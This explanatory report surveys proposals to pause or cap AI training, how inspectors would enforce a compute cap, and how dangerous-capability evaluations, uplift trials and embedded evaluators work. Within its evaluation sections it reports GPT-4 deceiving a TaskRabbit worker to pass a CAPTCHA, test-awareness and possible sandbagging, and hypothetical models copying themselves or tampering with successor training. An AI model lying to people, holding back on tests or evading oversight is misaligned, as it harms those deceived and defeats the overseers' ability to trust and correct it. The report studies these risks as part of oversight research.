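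### What Bourgon asked the Senate to do

Bourgon submitted his statement on 6 December 2023 to the Senate forum on catastrophic risk. His long-term aim was a coalition of countries that would not build smarter-than-human AI, or let anyone else build it, until scientists broadly agreed it was safe. But he did not ask Congress to adopt a cap, and he gave no figure in FLOP.

Many of Bourgon's near-term proposals resembled what supporters of testing and licensing wanted. He proposed a new federal office with the power to license frontier development. Until that office existed, companies would test their models for dangerous capabilities and report the results to the AI Safety Institute, a new body in the Commerce Department. If the results revealed a national security emergency, the institute could order development to stop. He also wanted public money for research on better tests, and clearer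 rules on when a developer is liable for damage.

His requests about hardware were aimed at the longer term. He asked for a registry of advanced chips, more money to enforce export controls, and research into ways of verifying whether a cluster was doing AI work. He also wanted the government to explore an alliance that would confine all frontier chips to a limited number of large clusters under common monitoring, with no exemption for any government or military. These measures would not themselves cap training compute, but a country that had them could impose a cap quickly. His statement shows that some people in 2023 who ultimately wanted to stop frontier training also wanted tests in the meantime, because tests were available and might reveal when to use stronger powers.

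### How inspectors would enforce a cap

Suppose governments adopt the 10^24 FLOP cap as Scher and colleagues propose it, and the imaginary company from earlier still wants to do its 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP run.

Officials first have to know where the chips are. Bourgon's registry would record each chip's location, owner and use, and the size of its cluster. Under Miotti's treaty, states would report their own large concentrations of hardware, and inspectors would check the reports. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips, so their proposal would have intelligence agencies and police search for existing chips using sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections.

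New chips are easier to handle because officials can follow each one from the factory, through packaging and testing, to the data center where it will run.

Next, governments require owners to move their chips into monitored data centers. Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s anywhere else, a set that cost about $500,000 in 2025. The H100 is the successor to the A100 and performs about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. At 40% of top speed, the largest unmonitored group could do this much:

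16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s

10^24 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years

A private group of 16 chips would need five years to reach the cap. It would take about 18 days to pass 10^22 FLOP, above which the proposal requires approval.

The developer then declares the run. A run below 10^22 FLOP needs no permission. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs approval, and inspectors check that it uses only methods from an approved list. The imaginary company's run is about 100 times over the cap, so officials reject it.

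Inspectors must also check that a data center is doing what its operator declared. At first they would have continuous physical access to the chips. Their main task is to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model), since the agreement permits inference. Koopmanschap and Barten list the available tools, including tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeating part of a declared run to see whether it gives the stated result. If inspectors still cannot tell whether the chips are being used for training, they can have the power switched off.

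Chips might one day help enforce a cap. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a built-in limit on operations, and a licensing system in which a chip works only while it holds a valid authorization. They concede that many of these mechanisms are not ready, especially those that require hardware changes.

Finally, someone has to act on violations. Miotti and Wasil want governments to run drills every few months, such as halting a training run or working with OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. If another country broke the agreement, Scher and colleagues would start with diplomacy and sanctions, but they leave open stronger measures to disrupt the prohibited work.

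### Would rivals abroad overtake?

The fullest exchange on these ideas took place on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2023. Scott Alexander summarized it in *Pause For Thought*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that all the participants thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about whether a pause was possible and whether it would help. The organizers could not find anyone to defend the plain six-month pause. Its critics, including people who had signed the letter, thought companies would need about six months to prepare their next large model anyway, so a pause that short might not delay anything.

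Belrose thought a realistic pause would cover only some Western countries. Other governments would invest heavily to get ahead, and the researchers who cared least about safety would go to work for laboratories in those countries, perhaps remotely. Companies inside the pause could secretly train models on hardware rented abroad. The pause would therefore stop the most careful developers but not the least careful.

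Supporters of a cap mostly accept this as an argument against acting alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Their proposed agreement therefore begins with those two governments and uses access to AI infrastructure, sanctions and controls on chip exports to bring in other countries. *Taking control* instead proposed that the United States or Britain adopt a national cap immediately and present a treaty to other countries about six months later.

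Countries might not agree to such a treaty. Gerald Monroe, another participant in the debate, pointed out that many had built nuclear weapons despite the dangers. Manheim replied that arms control had still left fewer nuclear states than there would otherwise have been, and that the world had successfully banned human cloning and the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. His examples show that countries can agree to give up a useful technology. They are weaker evidence about AI, because industry found substitutes for the chemicals and no army needed cloning, whereas governments expect advanced AI to bring wealth and military power. After the debate, Manheim thought that a full moratorium was harder than he had argued. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

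### What would happen when the cap was lifted?

Chips keep improving while a cap is in force. When the cap ends, developers can use several years of hardware improvements at once, and their models' abilities may jump. Participants in the debate called this stored-up potential an overhang. A sudden jump is dangerous because developers learn to correct a model's faults partly by working with slightly weaker models first.

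Belrose put numbers on it. If the performance that a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, then a ten-year pause contains four doublings:

2^(10 ÷ 2.5) = 2^4 = 16

If the computation that chips offer for the same money doubled every 2.5 years, it would grow 16 times in ten years and 256 times in twenty. Epoch AI's more recent growth rate of 49% a year would give about 54 times in ten years. Six months adds only 15 to 22% at these rates. The objection that a pause leads to a sudden jump when it ends is therefore strong against a cap that lasts for decades, but weak against the six-month pause proposed in the open letter. Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, also expected the jump to grow with the length of the pause.

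One reply is to lift the cap in steps. Miotti's yearly reviews could allow this, though Belrose doubted politicians would keep to a careful schedule once rival countries were catching up. Another is to limit chip production as well, which would reduce the stock of chips waiting to be used. Al Ramiah and colleagues would control factory output, and Scher and colleagues also include production caps. Belrose had objected that hardware is politically harder to restrict, since people also want GPUs for games and scientific work. Without such limits, even existing models would become more capable, because cheaper computing lets a model try many answers and compare them.

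The permanently falling ceiling Yudkowsky wanted avoids the jump that comes from lifting a cap. But it has to keep falling as methods improve, which makes it harder to enforce every year.

### Could developers hide their chips?

Inspectors cannot monitor a data center they have not found. Koopmanschap and Barten studied how small a facility can be before known methods can no longer detect it. Large facilities have cooling equipment that is visible in satellite images, but a small one looks like any other commercial building. The times in the table are based on the assumption that chips run at 40% of their top speed.

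| Facility, in H100 equivalents | Power | What an outsider would see | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of its size | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | 9.5 months | 79 years |

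A low cap leaves more room for error about where the danger begins, but it is much harder to enforce. A facility with 1,000 chips could exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP in a month, and satellites would probably miss it. One image classifier found every data center above 10 MW in its test set but missed all four smaller ones. Reaching 10^26 FLOP within a year, by contrast, requires a site large enough to detect by satellite.

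Deliberate concealment would make a cap harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody could rule out a hidden facility with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They report that Epoch AI had traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. Their analysis draws only on public research, and intelligence agencies can probably do better.

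The problem also grows over time, because the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year, according to an estimate Scher and colleagues use. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take less than 10^22 after a little over four years, and their agreement doesn't monitor runs that small. They therefore want to ban some research on algorithms as well as large runs. They expect the research ban to be enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Inspectors would interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers. Restricting research may slow progress, but it means governments would have to monitor people as well as machines, and avoiding that was one of the main attractions of a compute cap.

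### What would the world lose?

Most AI projects use far less than 10^24 FLOP, so Miotti and Wasil said that a cap would not affect the great majority of developers. That was fair for programs that detect tumors or trade shares, but the cap would have kept general-purpose models, the products people were adopting fastest, below the level of GPT-4. It would also have covered models that many people now run on their own hardware. Scher and colleagues estimated that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with published parameters, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10^24.

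Alexander guessed that AI had about a 20% chance of destroying the world, but that a world without advanced AI had a better than even chance of meeting disaster or steep decline within a century, perhaps through engineered diseases. He did not conclude that companies should hurry, because a short, well-timed pause might reduce the danger from AI without giving up its benefits. Those benefits are a stronger reason to oppose a permanent halt than a temporary one.

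Barnett thought a pause could easily last indefinitely. If companies must prove that a model is safe before the pause can end, he doubted they could do so within decades, since a dangerous model might hide its intentions. He also pointed to supposedly temporary moratoriums that became permanent, such as the one on above-ground nuclear tests. Scher and colleagues want years of success in alignment research and broad agreement that the methods work before anyone lifts the restrictions they propose. They argue for preparing for a long halt, because nobody knows how hard alignment is and governments could always end the halt early.

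Belrose expected a cap to damage the safety research it was meant to allow time for. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, safety researchers had no general-purpose model to experiment on. They relied on theory, most of which, in her view, turned out to be useless or misleading. A pause would limit them to testing their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4. Others in the debate thought the early theorists had got some important things right. Her objection applies more strongly to the 2023 treaty than to the open letter, because the treaty would also have taken GPT-4 away from researchers. MAGIC would have let the research continue, but only for the scientists it hired.

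### How intrusive would enforcement be?

Even if a global pause were possible, Belrose would oppose it. She feared that any body strong enough to enforce one everywhere could become a permanent tyranny. Alexander called this silly. He wrote that when global treaties fail, it is because countries don't sign them or the treaties don't work. He also thought voters would rebel once a ban affected their laptops. Manheim added that no arms control treaty had yet produced a world dictatorship.

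Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse powers to monitor chips and track researchers. They think the alternative is worse, because if a company built an obedient superintelligence, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. As safeguards, they suggest narrow legal powers and shared control among countries. They also note that the United States already inspects nuclear plants and restricts the publication of nuclear research.

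How intrusive a cap must be depends mainly on how low it is. At 10^26 FLOP, inspectors could concentrate on sites with thousands of chips, nearly all owned by large companies. Scher and colleagues propose a much lower cap, so they chose a threshold of 16 chips, which would affect university departments and small businesses. If training methods keep improving, governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues say would be morally undesirable even if it worked.

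The sharpest reactions to Yudkowsky's article were about the use of force. Some readers thought it insane to risk nuclear war by bombing Chinese data centers. Others thought the proposal was nothing unusual if AI really is more dangerous than nuclear weapons. One pointed out that Israel had bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected one in Syria in 2007 without starting a war. But neither country had nuclear weapons, so those strikes are weak evidence of what would happen after a strike on China.

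### Proposals since 2023

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements or for ways to verify them, four of which give compute figures. The proposal they list under Miotti is *A Narrow Path*, which he and others published in April 2025, not the 2023 treaty. They also include *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre.

| Proposal | Ban above | License or monitoring above |
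|---|---|---|
| Miotti's treaty, 2023 | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | 10^25 FLOP | No figure |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Aguirre, 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |

Miotti's limit thus rose a thousandfold in about a year and a half. The largest training run Epoch AI had confirmed by mid-2026, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would have been legal under the new figure. But *A Narrow Path* also limits a cluster's speed to 10^19 FLOP/s, which is roughly 10,000 H100s. A cluster running at 40% of that speed would need about four years to complete the same run. The speed limit gives inspectors time to discover a forbidden run before it finishes.

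MIRI's 2025 agreement keeps the old cap but drops the most disruptive part of the 2023 treaty. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models and ban only new training above the cap. They would also limit further training of existing models, to 10^23 FLOP according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They list the plan's drawbacks, including the loss of the American lead in AI, losses for industry and financial markets, and the risk that inspections would leak secrets. Because no government is ready to sign, they propose starting with confidence-building and transparency measures and adding restrictions later.

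The idea of stopping AI development reached the US Congress in 2026. In March, Senator Bernie Sanders tried to limit the supply of compute. His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would halt the construction of new data centers until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. In September, he and Representative Greg Casar went further with a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

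The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. According to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The bill would direct the government to seek agreements against superintelligence in other countries, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders).

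*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, defines the systems it bans by what they can do, not by how much compute was used to train them. It covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that people could easily modify to do so. It also covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its model Astra, and the company's president said it might qualify as AGI. If he was right, the ban could cover a product already on sale, as Miotti's treaty would have done in 2023. Someone would have to test Astra to settle the question, whereas under a compute cap an official could have added up the operations used to train it.

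## Can tests show whether a model is dangerous?

Whether OpenAI's Astra matches people across a broad range of tasks depends on which tasks testers pick, which people attempt them and how close counts as a match. Tests for dangerous abilities involve the same choices, and testers also can't carry out the harm itself.

### How testers build an evaluation

Suppose the imaginary company has finished its run of 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP and wants to know whether the new model would help someone make a biological weapon. The evaluators begin by specifying who the attacker is, what that person already knows, and what stops them now. An amateur needs help with basic laboratory work, whereas a trained virologist might use a model only to solve one rare problem.

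The evaluators then break the harm into tasks that they can set safely and score fairly. Written questions are the cheapest, because a model can answer thousands of them in an afternoon. Other tasks have the model do a job on a computer, such as breaking into a practice network. The most expensive tests give people the model and record what they can do with it. In biology, evaluators use harmless materials, so they must assume that someone who can do the harmless version could also do the dangerous one.

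Next, evaluators try to draw out the model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation. Most released models refuse dangerous requests, but a model that refuses may still be able to do the task, and a determined user may find a way around the refusal. If the company publishes the parameters, anyone can train the refusals away. Careful evaluators therefore switch off the safety filters, give the model useful tools and let it try many times.

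A high score means little until the evaluators know what people can do without the model. They measure the difference as uplift:

uplift = success rate with the model ÷ success rate without it

If 10 of 100 people succeed with a search engine, and 20 of another 100 succeed when they also have the model, the uplift is 2. The uplift depends on what the comparison group may use. If that group has last year's model, each new release may seem to add little, but five releases that each bring an uplift of 1.3 over the previous one bring a total uplift of 1.3^5, or about 3.7.

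Someone has to decide how much uplift is too much. No experiment can determine that threshold, because it depends on how many people would attempt an attack, how much damage a successful one would do, and how much risk the public will accept in exchange for the model's benefits. Later in 2023, companies began to publish policies that call for action at such thresholds.

### What testers did in 2023

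Before OpenAI released GPT-4, it gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose testing team later became the independent evaluator METR. ARC tested whether the model could keep itself running without human help by gathering money and computing power and copying itself to new machines. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), ARC connected the model to a program that let it run code, reason in steps and hand work to copies of itself. The tasks included setting up a language model on a new server and running a phishing attack against a particular person. ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating by itself.

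In one famous episode, GPT-4 needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out programs. It messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, who asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

ARC could not fine-tune GPT-4, and the version OpenAI released could handle longer texts than the versions ARC tested. The test therefore covered a somewhat weaker model than the one the public got. This probably didn't matter, because GPT-4 was so far from being able to keep itself running on the internet without human help, but a model closer to having that ability would have needed a more thorough test.

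Work on biological risk in 2023 relied on expert red-teaming. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described it to a Senate subcommittee on 25 July (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). Anthropic and biosecurity specialists had spent six months studying how AI might help people misuse biology. Amodei said that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks, which keeps the public safer. He said models at the time could fill in some of those steps, "albeit incompletely and unreliably", and extrapolated that in two to three years there would be a substantial risk of models filling in all of them.

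Amodei said that every official Anthropic had briefed found the results disquieting. Outsiders could not check the results, because he gave the senators no scores and no comparison with people who lacked the model. An expert who questions a model also notices when an answer is wrong, which the amateur in the threat scenario may not. Amodei told the senators that the science of testing was "in its infancy" and asked them to fund it. Three months later, Executive Order 14110 required some developers to report red-team results.

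The most influential attempt to organize these tests was *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues from other AI companies, universities and nonprofits. They distinguished dangerous capability evaluations, which test what harm a model is able to do, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it tends to use its abilities harmfully. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyberattacks, deception, persuasion, help with weapons, and a model's ability to spread copies of itself.

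Shevlane and his colleagues proposed that a developer treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that the model itself had harmful aims. Test results would help developers decide whether to continue training, whether to release the model, how tightly to secure it and what to tell outsiders. The researchers wanted developers to test smaller experimental models first and to keep testing during the main training run. They were planning for a field that barely existed, and they warned that people might trust the results too much.

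### Why test rather than count operations?

A test measures danger directly, or at least much more directly than training compute does. Amodei compared future models to cars and airplanes, which are very useful but can kill people if badly designed. A compute cap would be like a ban on airplanes above a certain weight, which regulators don't impose. Amodei wanted each new model to pass a battery of safety tests before release, some of them run by outside experts and government national security staff.

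A cap at 10^26 FLOP would have stopped the imaginary company, but under capability testing it could keep its model if the tests found nothing alarming. Testing can also catch small models that a compute threshold misses, such as o3-mini or a model trained only on biological data.

Events in 2026 gave this argument some support. The Trump administration had opposed most AI oversight, but by May it was considering a process for evaluating advanced models before release, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*. Officials were worried about Mythos, an Anthropic model, because it could find and exploit security flaws in software. The size of its training run had little to do with their concern.

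Tests can reveal that a small model is dangerous, but developers publish far too many small models for anyone to examine each one closely. Regulators who rely on tests still need a first filter, such as compute, to choose which models to test.

### What happened when novices went into the laboratory

By 2025, leading models were beating experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this meant the models could help amateurs do more in a laboratory. The randomized trial, the largest and longest of its kind, ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates.

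A statistician randomly assigned 76 participants to work with the internet alone. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Each participant had up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who marked the results did not know who had used a model.

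The five tasks stood in for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants practiced measuring tiny volumes of liquid, grew human cells, assembled pieces of DNA, produced a harmless virus and measured genetic material. The main measure of success was completing the middle three tasks.

| Result | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
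| Grew the cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Success rate that specialists and skilled forecasters predicted for the core tasks | 27.0% | 12.0% |

The models made no significant difference to the main result. The uplift was 5.2 ÷ 6.6, or about 0.79, which would mean that the models slightly hindered people. But this figure is very uncertain because there were only nine successes in total (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). If the models had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it, because so few people finished.

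Hong and colleagues found more signs that AI models helped when they counted partial progress. The group with AI models got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked and succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner. The researchers then combined all five tasks using a statistical model chosen after the experiment, and estimated a 1.4-fold uplift for a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests that those AI models gave novices modest help, and makes a fivefold or tenfold effect unlikely.

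The participants' records help explain why the results differed from those of the written tests. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for the DNA task they often suggested wrong sequences or materials, and a novice had no way to tell. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because a video shows what to do with your hands. Some participants barely used the models, and 40% of the group never uploaded a picture of their work. But those who used the models most did no better at growing cells, so more use alone would not have solved the problem.

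The trial took place two years after Amodei made his forecast, and the models did not come close to turning ordinary students into capable virologists. But Amodei was speaking of "many more actors", who could include people with some training. His two to three years also ran until the summer of 2026, and the trial tested no models newer than August 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since later models, specialized biological tools and more practiced users could all do better. However, they supplied the laboratory and the materials, which made the work easier than a real project would be.

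The trial's plan was registered in advance, and the trial was independently marked. Two of its funders, including the AI industry's Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. The trial is much better evidence about novices than any question-and-answer score, but it was slow. The results came out in February 2026, six months after the last session, and by then the companies had newer models.

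### When models outgrow the test

A test stops being useful for comparing models once they get nearly everything right, and researchers then call the benchmark saturated. METR has had this problem with its best-known measure, the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can do.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It then has a model attempt the tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. In simplified form:

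chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. With k = 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours would succeed on about 80% of tasks that take a person 7 hours and about 21% of those that take 100 hours.

The original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). That left little room. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the best public models at about one hour in March 2025 and found that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate:

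3 doublings × 3.6 months = 10.8 months from one hour to eight

Within about a year, the models became too capable for the suite to measure well. Near the top of the scale, a few tasks and technical decisions determine the result. For example, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one curve-fitting mistake cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less.

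For its November 2026 update, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment and colleagues measured horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried METR's coding and optimization tasks, so even a new test left little gap between the models and the people they were compared with.

The other difficulty is that programs can't check every kind of work. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving at this kind of work too. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's evaluation design "borderline above the bar",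 while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. But these judgments depend on who marks the work, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends to remain hard to establish. This is a problem for regulators because choosing a research direction or planning an attack is closer to this kind of work than to a coding exercise.

Outside checks of METR's time horizon support its trend more than its exact values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off, so a measured horizon of 10 hours might be anywhere from about 4 to 23.

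Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another problem using data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people about 30 minutes are barely harder for models than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A law that set a danger level in hours would need to account for this, and the level would also have to be clear of the measurement error.

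### What a clean result leaves open

If a tester looks for a dangerous ability and doesn't find it, the model may lack it, or the tester may not have tried hard enough. Some of this is plain statistics. Suppose a model fails a task in all of 100 independent attempts. Its true success rate could still be as high as 3%, since a model with that rate would fail every time in about one set of 100 in twenty:

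0.97^100 ≈ 0.05

An attacker who could make 100 attempts and tell which had worked would then succeed about 95% of the time. More testing narrows the range but never brings it to zero.

Whether testers find a dangerous ability depends more on effort than on luck. A better prompt, an extra tool or some fine-tuning can reveal an ability that earlier testers missed, and after a model's release millions of people look for such improvements. ARC, for example, could not fine-tune GPT-4 when testing it. An evaluator with two weeks and a small budget therefore measures the least a model can do, and has to add a margin for what others will find.

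Testers can also look only for harms they have thought of. Supporters of a cap stressed this in 2023, and Amodei, who favored testing, partly conceded the point, telling the senators that it was hard to find every bad behavior without first releasing a model widely. At the same hearing, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, supported outside testing but wanted a higher standard. He thought AI should eventually be as predictable by analysis as an airplane's autopilot, and noted that nobody understood how the large language models of the time worked inside. A model could not meet that standard just by passing tests, and no model now on sale meets it.

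The last difficulty, peculiar to AI, is that a model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in ordinary use. Apollo Research, a nonprofit turned company that studies deceptive AI, lists this among the limits of outside testing in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recounts joint work with OpenAI showing that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how models behave. Good behavior in a test is therefore weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere, and a low score might in principle come from a model that held back.

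These problems can bias results in either direction. In the laboratory trial, written scores made the models seem more useful to novices than they were, while poor elicitation makes a model seem less capable than it is. Regulators can also learn more from a dangerous result than from a safe one, because a model that has done something once can certainly do it.

### Testing before the model is finished

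Until recently, outside evaluators often received a model shortly before its public release, when the company might already have been using it for months. Apollo Research argues that some of the worst risks of losing control arise during this internal use. A model with harmful aims might run copies of itself inside the company without permission or tamper with the training of its successor. Apollo says final testing could not have caught a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

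A developer can test saved copies while training continues, as Shevlane and his colleagues recommended, and stop if a result is alarming. This shortens the time a dangerous ability could go unnoticed, but a model must still be trained to have an ability before anyone can measure it. Supporters of a cap consider this the decisive objection to relying on tests. The objection is weaker if abilities grow gradually, because frequent tests then give warning in time. If abilities jump between two tests, the dangerous model exists before anyone knows.

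Apollo also argues that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model and what staff do when they see something worrying. Testing the model alone cannot assess these procedures, so evaluators have to be inside the company.

### Who runs the tests?

Developers do most of the testing. They get access to the model first, know how they trained it and can change it. They also lose money if the result delays a launch, so nearly everyone who supported testing in the 2023 debate wanted someone other than the developer involved.

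The federal government gave that job to the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration created in late 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Trump administration later renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Goldman reported in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and had just signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Government testers can use secret knowledge about weapons that private testers lack.

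But much of CAISI's work depends on the cooperation of the companies it examines. In January 2026, Congress approved up to $10 million to expand the center, about a seventh of Heim and Koessler's estimate for renting the chips for one training run of 10^26 FLOP. The center's leadership has also been unsettled, and the administration dismissed one new director within days of his appointment. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Goldman that she feared evaluations would become a political tool.

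Outside evaluators gained much closer access in the autumn of 2026, after companies promised the White House that they would work with independent assessors. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff would have access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic argued that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Instead, it would let evaluators see the information and report their conclusions. It also said evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace.

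OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers the research groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with its own agreed scope. Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect behavior such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator | Access | Limits on what it may publish |
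|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, similar to employees | Anthropic cannot veto a report but can require redactions |
| Other evaluators at Anthropic, such as SecureBio | Less than METR | Narrower rights to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, covering training, tests and internal use | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays; Apollo may explain the limits on its work |
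| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff on site for six weeks, covering OpenAI's alignment tests | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it fell short of Altman's pledge but welcomed it because the evaluators were credible and OpenAI had let them in voluntarily. Voluntary access is a weaker form of oversight, however, because the company can narrow it later.

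METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first major product of this arrangement, examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see where the gaps are, but they must trust METR for much of the case. METR added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to read it.

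## Can test results decide when development must stop?

Capability tests restrain developers only if the results have consequences. In autumn 2023, several AI safety researchers promoted the conditional pause as a middle way between a compute cap and testing alone. Under this approach, a developer would stop if a dangerous capability appeared before the matching safeguards were ready.

Such a commitment was usually called a responsible scaling policy. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) asked each developer to state which test results would make it unsafe to continue, which protections it was relying on, how it would test, what it would do if a model became too capable for those protections, and how outsiders could check. Suppose a model could walk an amateur through making a biological weapon. A developer that could not stop users from getting this help would have to keep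 the model out of use, even inside the company. If it could not protect the model from theft, it would also have to stop building more models like it. METR expected voluntary promises to be too weak on their own and hoped they would serve as practice for regulation.

### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic (2023) published the first such policy on 19 September 2023. It covered catastrophes directly caused by a model, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs.

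| Level | What the model can do | Required before training or storing it | Required before using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing dangerous, such as a chess program | Nothing | Nothing |
| ASL-2 | Gives some dangerous information, but too unreliably to matter; Anthropic put its own Claude 2 here | Security against opportunistic attackers, and tests for signs of ASL-3 | Usage rules, and training to refuse harmful requests |
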